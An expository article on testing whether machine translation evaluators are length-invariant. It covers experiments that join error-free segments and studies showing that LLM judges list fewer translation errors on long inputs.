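# Testing whether evaluators are length-invariant by joining error-free segments

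## What length invariance means for an evaluator of text

Machine translation evaluation scores how well a translation conveys its source text. Careful scoring by human experts remains the standard, but it is slow and expensive, so researchers mostly rely on automatic evaluators, programs that take in a translation and return a score. The score should rise and fall with the quality of the translation and stay the same when the text gets longer but no better or worse. An evaluator with this second property is length-invariant. One way to test for it is to join short pieces of translation that experts have found free of errors into longer and longer passages, and check whether the score changes.

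### Kinds of evaluator

Every year WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, runs a competition in which teams submit evaluators and the organisers compare the scores with human ratings of the same translations. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) lists 48 evaluators for the 2025 round. They differ in what they take as input. A reference-based metric compares the translation with a reference, which is a second translation of the same source that a professional wrote from scratch. A quality estimation (QE) metric uses only the source and the translation. *REBEAL* (2026), a study of how contaminated references affect scores, uses QE metrics as its fixed baseline because changes to the reference can't affect their output. Some models can work either way, such as the one built at Google and described in *MetricX-24*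 (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024), which accepts the source, the reference or both. New text has no reference, so outside benchmarks QE is usually the only option.

Evaluators also differ in how they are made to assess quality. A learned metric is a neural network that developers train to reproduce human ratings. Juraska and colleagues trained MetricX-24 first on overall ratings, then on a mixture of those and ratings derived from marked errors. Such a metric returns a single number without reasons. An LLM judge is a large language model that a researcher prompts or fine-tunes to list the errors in a translation or to grade it. GEMBA V2, one of the judges in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), first marks errors and then gives a rating from 0 to 100.

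The boundary between learned metrics and LLM judges is getting blurry. MetricX-25 is a learned metric built on Gemma 3, a large language model. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) reports that MetricX-25 clearly improves on its predecessor, MetricX-24, on individual segments (the one or two sentences, sometimes a paragraph, in which test sets store their text). In the 2025 competition, LLM judges were best at telling which translation system was better overall, but some much older reference-based metrics beat both families on individual segments. One of these was chrF, which counts overlapping strings of characters.

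### Counting errors

Most of these evaluators directly or indirectly imitate a human rating scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). An annotator reads the source and the translation, marks each error, and gives it a category and a severity. The usual penalties for each severity come from *Experts, Errors, and Context*, by Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021). They fixed the penalty for a minor error at 1, tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error, and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between ranking systems stably and telling them apart. The exceptions are minor punctuation errors, which get 0.1, and segments too garbled to analyse, which get 25. Annotators could mark at most five errors per segment, so a segment's total penalty ranges from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst).

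An annotator tutorial in *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) uses the German sentence *Der Hund ist rausgerannt*, "the dog ran outside". The translation "The dog walked outside" contains a minor error, and "The dog stayed inside" contains a major one. With a penalty of 1 for a minor error and 5 for a major one, a text with one of each has a total penalty of 6.

Many evaluators score out of 100 instead, with 100 the best. Going from one scale to the other means multiplying penalties by four and subtracting:

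$$\text{score} = 100 - 4 \times \text{total penalty}$$

A minor error therefore costs 4 points and a major error 20, and the text with a penalty of 6 scores 76. The conversion is handy for reading results. If an evaluator gives 96 to a flawless text, it has in effect charged for one minor error that does not exist, even if it never lists errors at all. Such a phantom charge is a false error. (The direction of the scale is a regular source of confusion. MetricX outputs the penalty itself, from 0 to 25, so researchers flip its sign before comparing it with anything else.)

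The weights are a convention with some empirical support. Kocmi and colleagues had annotators mark errors and then give an overall score from 0 to 100. The weights that best reproduced the overall score were 4.8 for a major error and 1 for a minor one. The convention handles length badly. Kocmi and colleagues point out that a text with two major errors scores −10, and that repeating the source and its translation lowers the score to −20, although the translation is no worse. Some researchers therefore divide the penalty by the amount of text. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), a study of meme translation, keeps the weights of 5 and 1 but reports the penalty per subtitle entry or per meme. Researchers disagree about whether a score should reflect the total penalty or this error density, but both are zero for an error-free text of any length, which makes such text well suited to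 a test.

### The definition

The formal definition comes from Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*. Let $x$ be a source text and $y$ its translation. Write $\hat{\theta}(x,y)$ for the evaluator's score and $\theta$ for the true quality, meaning the score that careful human assessment would give. Let $l$ be a length, for instance the number of tokens (the word pieces into which language models split text) in the source or in the translation. Then

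$$\operatorname{Bias}(\hat{\theta}, l) = \mathbb{E}[\hat{\theta}(x,y)] - \theta$$

where the expectation is an average over all source–translation pairs of length $l$. With higher scores meaning better quality, a positive value says that the evaluator is too generous at that length, and a negative value that it is too harsh.

Now compare two lengths, $l_1$ and $l_2$, using texts that all have the same true quality. Subtract one bias from the other and $\theta$ drops out:

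$$\operatorname{Bias}(\hat{\theta}, l_2) - \operatorname{Bias}(\hat{\theta}, l_1) = \mathbb{E}_{l_2}[\hat{\theta}] - \mathbb{E}_{l_1}[\hat{\theta}]$$

An evaluator is length-invariant if this difference is zero for every pair of lengths. Otherwise it has a length bias, meaning that the gap between its average score and true quality changes with length. Suppose an evaluator gives flawless one-segment texts an average of 96 out of 100 and flawless five-segment texts an average of 90. It is 4 points too harsh on the first and 10 points too harsh on the second, so the effect of length is 6 points. An evaluator that averaged 96 on both would be inaccurate but length-invariant.

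Because of the subtraction, whoever runs the test does not need to know the true quality, only that it is the same at both lengths. This requirement is weaker than it first looks, but much of the argument over these tests is about whether anyone has met it. The subtraction also makes invariance a property of averages, so a single passage's score may rise or fall by a few points as the passage grows without the evaluator being biased.

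### Why a correlation in ordinary data is not enough

There seems to be a much easier test. Take a large set of translations with scores attached, plot score against length, and look at the slope. The trouble is that in ordinary data true quality also varies with length, so the average score at length $l$ is the sum of two things:

$$\mathbb{E}_l[\hat{\theta}] = \mathbb{E}_l[\theta] + \operatorname{Bias}(\hat{\theta}, l)$$

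where the bias is now measured against the average true quality at that length. A falling line could come from either term. And there is good evidence that the first term does fall. In the English–German data of Kocmi and colleagues, human scores correlate with the length of the source at −0.16 and with the length of the translation at −0.06. Proietti and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, looked for ways to predict from the source alone which texts a system would translate badly. Simply counting tokens gave a rank correlation of 0.121 with human scores, where 1 would be perfect. That is low, but the two large language models that they asked to judge the difficulty did worse, at between 0.072 and 0.104. Longer texts do tend to get somewhat worse translations, so an evaluator with no bias whatever would still show a downward slope.

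In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) plotted scores from XCOMET-Ensemble, a leading learned metric at the time, against the length of Chinese–English translations. Scores fell with length, and translations of more than 400 characters almost never scored above 0.9. Human annotators had rated many of those long translations perfect or nearly so, which looks a lot like bias in the metric, but the trend line through the human ratings also sloped downward. Perrella and colleagues concluded that such a bias may be hard to detect without purpose-built data.

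Their suspicion also rested on a "sentinel" metric they trained, which receives only the source and never the translation, so it can learn nothing about translation quality except which sources tend to be translated badly. When they computed correlations over translations of different sources, this metric ranked above COMET, a respected learned metric that also reads the translation. XCOMET-Ensemble's scores correlated more strongly with the sentinel's (0.750) than with the human ratings (0.650). Part of that correlation is unsurprising, since the two models have a similar design and were trained on largely the same data. Still, it suggests that learned metrics may use features of the source, including its length, as a shortcut.

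Subtracting human scores from the evaluator's and plotting the difference against length would work if the human scores were perfect, but actual human scores depend heavily on who gives them. When Kocmi and colleagues hired experienced annotators to repeat an MQM campaign on a subset of the same translations, the new team marked 0.53 errors per segment where the original team had marked 3.37. The average score was −1.2 instead of −7.1, a difference larger than the penalty for a major error. A difference that stayed the same at every length would do no harm, but if one team marks more errors per sentence, the gap between the teams' scores grows as sentences are added. The limit of five errors per segment, which Freitag and colleagues introduced "to temper the effect of long segments", also distorts the comparison, because it keeps human scores from falling further for the long, bad texts that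 would otherwise score lowest.

Perrella and colleagues recommend comparing only translations of the same source when ranking metrics. This removes most of the confusion, because the translations share the source's length and difficulty. But it also removes most of the variation in length, so it doesn't show how the evaluator treats long texts compared with short ones.

### Joining verified segments

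The tester can avoid this problem by building texts that vary in length but not in quality. The tester starts with verified segments, whose translations human experts have checked and which the tester treats as error-free. The evaluator then scores the first segment of a document alone, the first two as one text, the first three, and so on, as Zhang and colleagues did with professionally revised translations. If the segments contain no errors and joining them introduces none, every passage has a total penalty of zero and the same true score, so nobody has to rate the passages again. $\mathbb{E}_l[\theta]$ is then constant, and any slope in the average score against length comes from the evaluator.

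This matters in practice because developers increasingly use QE scores to make decisions, such as which translations to keep as training data. If they used the imaginary evaluator from before and kept only translations scoring above 92, they would keep an average flawless one-segment text but discard an average flawless five-segment text. The resulting data would have too few good long translations, so a system trained on it would have less to learn from on the texts that are hardest to translate.

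The other main use is reranking, in which a system produces several candidate translations and a QE metric picks one. Mrozinski, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation*, tried this on whole documents between English and Japanese, with up to 32 candidates each. Their best learned metric raised the quality of the chosen translation by 5.09 points on BLEURT-20, a reference-based metric, but by only 2.34 on the longest documents, of 512 to 1,024 source tokens. For their best LLM judge, the gains were 4.30 and 1.40. These figures don't measure length bias, since Mrozinski and colleagues attribute the decline largely to the 512-token input limit of most of the evaluators they used. Reranking is also less exposed to length bias than filtering, because all candidates share a source and any penalty for a long source applies to all of them equally.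 An evaluator's preference for long or short text can distort the choice only when the candidates themselves differ in length.

They also found that giving CometKiwi, a learned QE metric trained on single sentences, a whole document at once led to better choices than scoring the sentences separately and averaging. So people have a good reason to give evaluators longer texts than the ones they were built for. Test sets are getting longer too, and the organisers of the 2025 WMT competition deliberately picked longer texts.

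Evaluators' behavior on such texts has been interpreted in three ways. Zhang and colleagues defend the first, that scores fall as correct text accumulates and that this fall is a length bias. Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, support a second, nearly opposite interpretation for LLM judges, which in their tests reported fewer errors in a document read whole than in the same document read piece by piece. The third is that scores drift with length but comparisons between translations of the same text mostly survive. Choosing among them depends on whether the verified segments are really free of errors, how a score should change when correct text is added, and which controls separate length from other things that change with it. It is also unclear how far results from joined passages apply to wordier translations and to tasks other than translation, and whether skewed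 training data causes the scores to fall.

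## The view that falling scores on correct text show a length bias

The main evidence for a length bias comes from an experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2025 and revised in 2026. They work at Google and Carnegie Mellon University, and one of them, Markus Freitag, helped build MetricX-24, one of the metrics they criticise.

This view starts from the way MQM penalties add up, which means a long translation with a few scattered slips can score below a short, bad one. A ten-sentence passage with a minor error in every second sentence has a total penalty of 5, the same as a single sentence with a major mistranslation. When researchers average such scores over a test set, the long texts dominate the average because they have the largest penalties. An evaluator trained on these scores could learn to mark text down for being long, and its scores for error-free text would then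 fall as the text got longer.

### How the passages are built

The texts come from WMT24++, a collection of English documents with professional translations into 55 languages and dialects. It includes literary texts, news, speech and social media posts. The translators could see each document in full, and professionals then revised the translations. Revisers normally change as little as they can, but here they often rewrote a translation completely to make it more accurate and fluent, so Zhang and colleagues treat the revised versions as error-free. They used the ten most widely spoken languages in the collection: German, Chinese, Spanish, French, Japanese, Korean, Hindi, Arabic, Russian and Portuguese.

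From each document they took the first five segments, $s_1$ to $s_5$, each about one or two sentences long, and joined them into five nested passages:

$$p_i = s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_i$$

Passage $p_1$ is the first segment alone, and $p_5$ is all five. The source and the translation grow together, and the evaluator scores each passage in one go. The longest passages have roughly five to ten sentences, or a paragraph or two. They are long compared with the single segments on which developers usually train and test evaluators, but the experiment doesn't cover whole articles or chapters.

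Each longer passage contains the shorter ones, so the comparison stays within one document. If the topic is difficult, or the first segment contains an unusual but correct phrase that an evaluator wrongly marks as an error, that affects both the short and long passages. This wouldn't be true if the passages came from different documents.

Zhang and colleagues used five consecutive segments, rather than five drawn at random from the whole collection, because consecutive segments share a topic and a genre. They also read naturally when joined. If the second segment begins with "she", the reader knows from the first who "she" is, and because the translators worked on the whole document, the pronoun in the translation should fit as well. A careful human reader might also mark down the abrupt shifts between random segments, so a lower score for such a text would be weak evidence of a length bias.

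When a passage is too long for an evaluator, the software cuts off the end, and a translation that has lost its last sentence looks like one with a serious omission. MetricX-24 had the smallest input limit of the evaluators, at 512 tokens, so Zhang and colleagues discarded every document whose first five segments came to more than 500 tokens, as counted by MetricX-24's own tokenizer. This left between 37 documents (for Hindi) and 54 (for Japanese). The ten languages share their English sources, so Hindi presumably has fewer documents because its translations take up more tokens. Juraska and colleagues apply the 512-token limit to the source and the translation separately, which makes it even less likely that cut-off text explains any fall in MetricX's scores.

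The last step is to subtract the score of the first passage. If $M$ is the evaluator's score and a language has $N$ documents, the average change by passage $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{d=1}^{N}\left[M(p_i^{d}) - M(p_1^{d})\right]$$

$\Delta_5$ is the difference used to define length invariance, with one segment as the short length and five as the long one, so it should be about zero for a length-invariant evaluator. The subtraction also removes differences between languages. An evaluator might give equally good translations an average of 95 in German and 88 in Hindi, and without the subtraction that 7-point gap could hide a smaller effect of length.

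The subtraction doesn't show how accurately the evaluator scored the first passage. A flawless text deserves 100, and the first passage can't score higher than that, so the score on five segments is at least as far below 100 as it is below the first passage's score.

### How far the scores fell

Zhang and colleagues tested six QE metrics. Two were learned metrics, MetricX-24 QE and CometKiwi. The other four were LLM judges using AutoMQM, in which a language model lists the errors it finds and their severities, and a program converts the list into a penalty. One judge was a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 fine-tuned for the task. The other three (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were general-purpose models given only instructions and a few worked examples.

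The table shows how far scores fall, on a scale of 0 to 100, from one segment to five. Each range runs from the language with the smallest fall to the language with the largest. The last column shows the fall divided by four, the number of points deducted for a minor error on this scale.

| Evaluator | Type | Fall in points | Fall in minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | learned metric | 4.0–8.0 | 1.0–2.0 |
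| CometKiwi | learned metric | 1.5–5.6 | 0.4–1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | prompted LLM judge | 2.5–9.3 | 0.6–2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | prompted LLM judge | 5.4–13.5 | 1.4–3.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 | fine-tuned LLM judge | 1.7–5.3 | 0.4–1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | prompted LLM judge | 1.8–8.6 | 0.5–2.2 |

(For CometKiwi the last column is only a rough guide, because its own scale runs from 0 to 1 and has no fixed price for an error.)

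The average score fell in all 60 combinations of six evaluators and ten languages. If length had no effect and the averages varied only by chance, about half should have risen. The 60 results are not independent, since they all use the same English documents, but chance seems unlikely to produce such a uniform pattern.

The size of the fall varies widely between evaluators. Even the smallest fall for Qwen3-8B, 5.4 points, is larger than the largest for the fine-tuned Gemini 2.0. The type of evaluator doesn't predict the size well, since the two with the mildest falls are a learned metric and an LLM judge. More capable models can also show large falls. Gemini 2.5 Pro is far stronger than Llama-3.1-8B, but its scores fell by 8.6 points in its worst language, compared with 9.3 for Llama.

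The prompt may have contributed slightly to the drop in the three prompted judges' scores. Of its three worked examples, the only one without an error is two sentences long, while the one with a minor error is seven sentences long. A model could infer that longer texts tend to contain errors. But scores also fell for MetricX and CometKiwi, which take no prompt.

An average can also mislead if the scores of a few documents drop sharply while the rest stay level. Zhang and colleagues checked this for MetricX-24 QE by counting how often the five-segment passage scored lower than the first segment alone. It did in 80.1% of 472 cases, where a case is one document in one language. The share ranged from 68.8% in Arabic to 90.7% in Japanese. If rises and falls were equally likely, even the Arabic result of 33 or more falls in 48 documents would occur less than 1% of the time. The fall is therefore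 widespread, at least for this metric, although the figure of 472 overstates the sample size because the same English document can appear up to ten times.

In the first version of the study, the fall for MetricX-24 QE is much smaller, between 1.0 and 2.0, because the figures are on MetricX's raw scale. The result is the same, but the revision multiplied the figures by four to put all six evaluators on a common scale.

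### What a reference changes

All six evaluators worked without a reference. Zhang and colleagues also ran the nested passages through three versions of MetricX-24: the QE version, a reference-based version and the hybrid that accepts either kind of input. Scores still fell when a reference was available, but less steeply.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reference shows how long a good translation should be. Another, simpler reason may be that a reference-based metric can recognise a good translation by its similarity to the reference, which can be just as close for long texts as for short ones. Juraska and colleagues added training examples in which the translation was identical to the reference and the correct penalty was zero, but these helped little. A QE metric has no reference, so it must determine that a translation is free of errors by comparing it with the source text in another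 language.

The comparison also supports the bias reading because the passages were the same in all three runs. If hidden errors in them caused the whole fall, the reference-based version should have penalised those errors too, unless the reference made it worse at finding them. Dahan, Bawden and Yvon (2026), in *MetaDocEval*, provide some evidence against that possibility. They altered machine translations so that the individual sentences stayed acceptable but no longer fitted together, and checked whether metrics scored the original higher. On stretches of nine sentences, MetricX-24 with a reference scored the original above a version with altered conjunctions in 62% of cases. Without a reference, it barely beat chance. Part of that advantage is superficial, because the original wording often appears word for word in the reference. Still, a reference doesn't seem to make this metric worse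 at finding errors in longer text.

The first version of the study recommended combining QE metrics with reference-based ones wherever references exist. That helps only if the references are good. *REBEAL* reports that when the reference was in the wrong language, the English–German scores of xCOMET-XXL, a learned metric, fell from 0.83 for the shortest references to 0.24 for the longest. MetricX-24 reacted only weakly to the same fault at any length, so not all reference-based metrics behave this way.

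### From falling scores to a bias

Zhang and colleagues state their inference briefly. The translations are error-free, so appending segments "can only add correct content", and any fall is therefore due to length. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Each segment is free of errors.
2. Joining consecutive segments of a document adds no errors, so all five passages are error-free.
3. Error-free passages have the same true quality at any length.
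4. Apart from length, nothing that affects the score changes systematically between the first passage and the fifth.
5. Therefore a fall in the average score is an effect of length, and because true quality has stayed the same, it is a length bias.

If the four premises are true, the conclusion follows from the definition. Other researchers have given reasons to doubt each of the first three, and the fourth is also open to question.

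The claim that the segments are error-free rests on how the professionals produced them. Professional work is not always flawless. *REBEAL* is subtitled "Human References Are No Longer the Best Translation", and Juraska and colleagues warn that references are not always perfect. Zhang and colleagues concede that small imperfections could add up to a slight decline, but reply that the actual falls are far too large to be explained this way. The reply is convincing for Qwen3-8B, whose worst fall would require more than three minor errors in four added segments. It is weaker for the mildest results, such as CometKiwi's fall of 1.5 points, which amounts to less than half a minor error across the same four segments.

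Joining error-free segments can also produce a text with errors, because some errors exist only between sentences. In an example from Dahan and colleagues, a French text says that Tony Blair, Jacques Chirac and Gerhard Schröder meet in Berlin, and the next sentence begins with *elles*, the feminine form of "they". That sentence is correct French on its own but wrong after the first. This is a serious problem for tests that join sentences translated in isolation. It should matter much less for WMT24++, whose translators could see the whole document.

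The third premise, that error-free passages of different lengths have the same true quality, looks safe under MQM, since no errors means no penalty. The objection is that an evaluator can't know the text is error-free and must estimate how many errors it contains. More text leaves more room for errors, so a sensible estimate of the total could rise with length even when the true total is zero. Dahan and colleagues also found that MetricX-24's penalties rose with length on unaltered machine translations, and they accept that this may be desirable where longer stretches reveal more errors. According to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, MetricX-25's developers went further and removed the upper limit of 25 so that long texts could receive larger penalties, as they do from human annotators. Freitag and his colleague Tetsuji Nakagawa worked on both that metric and the length-bias study.

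A flawed text can deserve a penalty that grows with length while a flawless one deserves none, so there is no outright contradiction here. The objection is also compatible with a bias as Zhang and colleagues define it, because an evaluator that hedges in this way still gives longer flawless passages lower scores than they deserve. The dispute is over whether this bias is a defect that developers should remove or a consequence of reasonable guessing.

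The hardest premise to secure with this design is that only length changes. The fifth passage is longer than the first, but it also contains more joins and material from later in the document. The opening segment may also be unusual, for instance if it is a headline. Choosing consecutive segments keeps topic and genre steady but can't separate length from position, because longer passages always extend further into the document.

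The term "length bias" is also broader than the conclusion, which concerns only passages in which the source and the translation both get longer. When Zhang and colleagues compared longer and shorter translations of the same source, the learned metrics tended to favour the shorter one, while the LLM judges were roughly neutral or favoured the longer one. They attribute the falling scores to a shortage of long error-free examples in the training data, based on an analysis of MetricX-24 alone.

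Domhan and Zhu found that an LLM judge reports fewer errors in a whole document than in its parts combined. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the score falls as the passage grows, because one result compares a passage with the sum of its parts and the other compares a longer passage with a shorter one. Suppose a judge reports one false error in each of five segments when it scores them separately, and three when it scores them as one passage. The passage then scores lower than any single segment, even though the judge reports fewer errors in it than the five it reports across the separate segments.

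## The view that longer text makes evaluators miss errors

A few months before Zhang and colleagues published their results, Domhan and Zhu made nearly the opposite complaint about LLM judges. They also want evaluators to be length-invariant, but in the errors they list rather than the scores they give. A judge should find the same errors in a document whether it reads the document whole or one segment at a time. The judges listed fewer errors as the text got longer, so Domhan and Zhu conclude that judges overlook many errors in long documents.

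### The same translations in three sizes

The texts come from the 2024 WMT competition and are machine translations from English into German and Spanish and from Japanese into Chinese. WMT's annotators had already marked the errors in them under MQM. Unlike segments verified as error-free, these translations contain real errors, so the experiment can test whether a judge finds them.

Domhan and Zhu gave the judges the same translations in three sizes. A single segment averages 103 tokens, counting the source and the translation together. A whole document averages 507 tokens, or about five segments, which is similar to the longest passages in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. For the third size, Domhan and Zhu joined random groups of five documents, and each group averages 2,713 tokens. They joined the human annotations in the same way, so a document's errors are all the errors that annotators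 marked in its segments, and the human error count per document is the same in all three sizes.

Nested passages add new sentences at each step, so a judge might list fewer errors in the larger sizes because the added sentences are easier or come from later in the document. Here every sentence appears in every size, so a drop must come from reading the sentences together. The groups of five also introduce four topic shifts, because their documents are unrelated. The error count still falls from segments to whole documents, a step that doesn't add these shifts.

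The first version of Domhan and Zhu's study covers GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. The published version adds DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5, all with downloadable weights. The standard prompt is adapted from GEMBA-MQM, which shows the model three short worked examples and asks it to list each error with its type and severity. Domhan and Zhu also asked for an explanation of each error. This made GPT-4o and Haiku better at ranking translation systems, but their rankings still got worse on longer texts.

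### Fewer errors and often worse rankings

All three commercial models listed far fewer errors when they read a whole document than when they read its segments one by one. Domhan and Zhu show these counts only in charts, but their timing figures allow a rough estimate for two of the open models. Multiplying the errors listed per second by the running time, then dividing by the number of documents, gives the errors listed per document. By this estimate, Qwen2.5-32B listed about 4.7 errors per document when it read documents one at a time and 1.7 when it read them in groups of five. For DeepSeek-V3, the count fell from about 5.5 to 2.7.

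LLM judges report some false errors, and a judge that dropped only those on longer text would be improving, even though its list would be shorter. Domhan and Zhu therefore also measured system ranking accuracy, the share of pairs of translation systems that a judge puts in the same order as the human annotators. Guessing would get half the pairs right. Accuracy fell as the input grew for GPT-4o and Haiku, but Sonnet did not show the same decline. DeepSeek-V3 ranked 82.0% of pairs correctly from single documents and 72.6% from groups of five, so at least some of the errors it left out were useful for ranking.

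Qwen2.5-32B reported almost two thirds fewer errors in groups of documents than in single documents, yet its accuracy barely changed, going from 72.1% to 72.6%. Its accuracy on single documents was already poor, however. It rose to 80.6% when Domhan and Zhu had the model judge one sentence at a time, so the model had apparently been missing useful errors even in single documents.

More direct evidence comes from comparing the words a judge marks with the words human annotators marked. Domhan and Zhu measured this overlap with character F1, which is high only if the judge marks most of what the humans marked and little else. On long documents, judging one sentence at a time increased both the overlap and the number of errors the judge reported. At least some of the errors missing from the shorter lists were therefore ones that human annotators had also marked.

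*HiMATE* (2025), which presents a system that splits evaluation among several LLM agents, reports a similar pattern in ordinary data. On Chinese–English translations grouped by length, GEMBA-MQM's accuracy at locating errors stagnated or fell as the samples got longer. This is weaker evidence because the long samples are different texts from the short ones and may contain errors that are harder to find.

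### Are the judges just giving short answers?

Domhan and Zhu suggest that language models stop early because they rarely see long answers. In Chatbot Arena, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, 99% of the answers are shorter than 516 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers averaged about 300 tokens when it judged whole English–German documents, but totalled about 1,000 tokens per document when it judged the same documents one segment at a time. A complete list of errors would thus be longer than almost any answer in an ordinary chat.

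The explanation is plausible, but the figures of 300 and 1,000 tokens are not independent evidence for it, because an answer that lists fewer errors is bound to be shorter, whatever the reason for the omissions. The model might equally miss errors because it has too much text to attend to.

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a study of error detection in financial documents, found that models were best at finding errors in the final part of a document and worst in the middle. A judge that worked through a document in order and stopped once its answer reached a familiar length should instead miss the most errors near the end. Because the study did not test translation judging, it is only weak evidence that stopping early isn't the whole explanation.

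### Judging one sentence at a time

Domhan and Zhu's main remedy is focus sentence prompting. For a three-sentence document, the judge receives three prompts. Each contains the full source and translation, and the judge looks for errors in a different sentence of the translation each time. A program then combines the three lists of errors. The judge can still use the rest of the document, for instance to check what a pronoun refers to, but each answer only has to cover one sentence.

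The table compares this with the standard prompt. The error counts are the same kind of rough estimate as before.

| Judge and prompt | Errors per document, read singly | Errors per document, in groups of five | Ranking accuracy, read singly | Ranking accuracy, in groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, standard | 4.7 | 1.7 | 72.1% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, one sentence at a time | 8.9 | 8.6 | 80.6% | 82.3% |
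| DeepSeek-V3, standard | 5.5 | 2.7 | 82.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3, one sentence at a time | 11.0 | 10.6 | 85.0% | 86.6% |

With focus sentence prompting, the error counts hardly depend on length. Accuracy is slightly higher for groups than for single documents, but the other four documents in a group are unrelated and shouldn't help, so differences of a point or two are probably noise. The gains of 10 and 14 points over the standard prompt on groups are much too large to be noise.

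The method takes longer because the judge writes out many more errors. DeepSeek-V3 needed 156 minutes for the groups instead of 46. The repeated document text adds less computation than one might expect, because the software can store and reuse the part that the prompts share.

Focus sentence prompting also misses the omission of a whole sentence, because there is no translated sentence to ask the judge about. For very long texts, *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (2025) instead matches each piece of the translation to its source, scores the pairs with an existing metric, and averages the scores. Matching can expose an omitted sentence, since its source has no partner, but wrong matches introduce new mistakes. Domhan and Zhu avoid matching by having the judge find the relevant part of the source.

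They did not test whether judges use the surrounding text to catch errors between sentences. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* gives some reason to doubt that judges do. It compares coherent Korean translations with documents assembled from several systems' segments. All 14 automatic evaluators gave the two kinds practically equal scores, although human readers could usually tell which document came from a single translator.

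### Longer examples and fine-tuning

The worked examples in the standard prompt are only about a sentence long, which might lead a judge to list just a few errors in any text. Domhan and Zhu replaced them with five examples about as long as the text under evaluation. The judges then listed only slightly more errors, and their rankings still got much worse on long inputs, so the short examples are not the main cause.

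Fine-tuning worked better. Domhan and Zhu trained GPT-4o on 43,307 annotated examples from the 2023 competition (35,472 segments, 6,530 documents and 1,305 groups of five). Its error count then varied much less across the three sizes, and its ranking accuracy stayed high. This held for all three language pairs, even though only English–German appeared in the training data. They recommend fine-tuning where possible, partly because a judge that reads the whole document can still detect a missing sentence.

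On segments and single documents, the fine-tuned model listed fewer errors than GPT-4o did with the other methods, but it still ranked systems well. Domhan and Zhu attribute the lower count to the training data, in which human annotators had marked fewer errors. A judge that lists more errors is therefore not necessarily better, and comparing error counts is informative only when the same judge evaluates the same text in inputs of different lengths.

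They also tried asking the judge for an overall score instead of calculating one from the errors it found. This did not help on its own, as rankings still depended on length, but it worked well when combined with focus sentence prompting.

### Newer judges

GPT-4o and the Claude 3.5 models are from 2024, and much stronger models now exist. Studies from 2026 show that newer judges still miss errors, but they give less evidence about whether length is the reason.

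In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on single English–Russian segments. With the GEMBA-MQM prompt, it found 24.6% of the errors that professional linguists had marked, while another linguist found 46.8%. With more detailed instructions and carefully checked examples, it found 51.5%, and a combination of three models found 60.3%. A strong judge can therefore miss most of the errors even in a single segment, and a different prompt can double the number it finds. The study did not vary length, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 would miss even more in a long document.

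In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) of Apple tested four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1, on web texts in 70 language pairs. Most of the texts have several paragraphs, at around 140 words. The models agreed less with human annotators about minor errors than the annotators agreed with each other. They were also poor at recognising texts without errors. On that task, where 1 is perfect agreement, Gemini scored 0.15 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.00, although two human annotators scored only 0.18 with each other. DeepSeek's score would be expected from a model that marks errors in almost every text. The study did not test the same texts at different lengths either.

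A related experiment suggests that the problem may be fading in some models. Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, asked nine models to revise literary translations, either one segment at a time or in stretches of about 2,000 words. In the first round of revision, GPT-4o changed 17.7% of the text when it worked by segment but only 1.2% when it revised a whole stretch. For GPT-5.2 the figures were 27.8% and 25.8%, though Qwen3-32B, also a recent model, dropped from 31.8% to 1.1%. A model can rewrite a sentence that contains no error, so revising is not the same as judging, but GPT-5.2 doesn't do much less work just because the text is long. For their own evaluation, Tan and colleagues still used focus sentence prompting, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

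Where long text makes an LLM judge worse, it may degrade other evaluators more. When Mrozinski and colleagues used evaluators to choose among candidate translations, most did about equally well up to 256 source tokens and then declined quickly. An LLM judge led the others by the most on the longest documents, at least when a GPT model scored the chosen translations. That lead may be inflated if the scoring model shares the judge's preferences.

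### Two baselines for the same passage

None of this contradicts the falling scores on clean text, because the two studies use different baselines. Let $e(t)$ be the total penalty that an evaluator gives to a text $t$. Zhang and colleagues compare the five-segment passage $p_5$ with its first segment $s_1$:

$$e(p_5) - e(s_1)$$

Domhan and Zhu in effect compare it with all its segments scored separately, although they count errors instead of adding penalties:

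$$e(p_5) - \left[e(s_1) + e(s_2) + e(s_3) + e(s_4) + e(s_5)\right]$$

The sum in brackets is the additive baseline. Suppose an evaluator reports an average of 0.4 false minor errors on each of five clean segments and 1.0 on the joined passage. A single segment scores 98.4 out of 100 and the passage scores 96, so Zhang and colleagues would find a length bias of 2.4 points. But the evaluator reports a total of 2.0 false errors on the separate segments, so Domhan and Zhu would find that it reports half as many on the joined passage. Both findings hold whenever the penalty for the passage is larger than the penalty for one segment but smaller than the sum of the segment penalties.

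Domhan and Zhu's data show this pattern on flawed text. Qwen2.5-32B listed about 4.7 errors in a single document and about 8.3 in a group of five, while adding up its counts for five single documents would give about 23. For DeepSeek-V3 the corresponding figures are roughly 5.5, 13.4 and 27. The number of errors listed rises with length, but much more slowly than the amount of text. Some of the rise is correct, because five flawed documents contain more errors than one.

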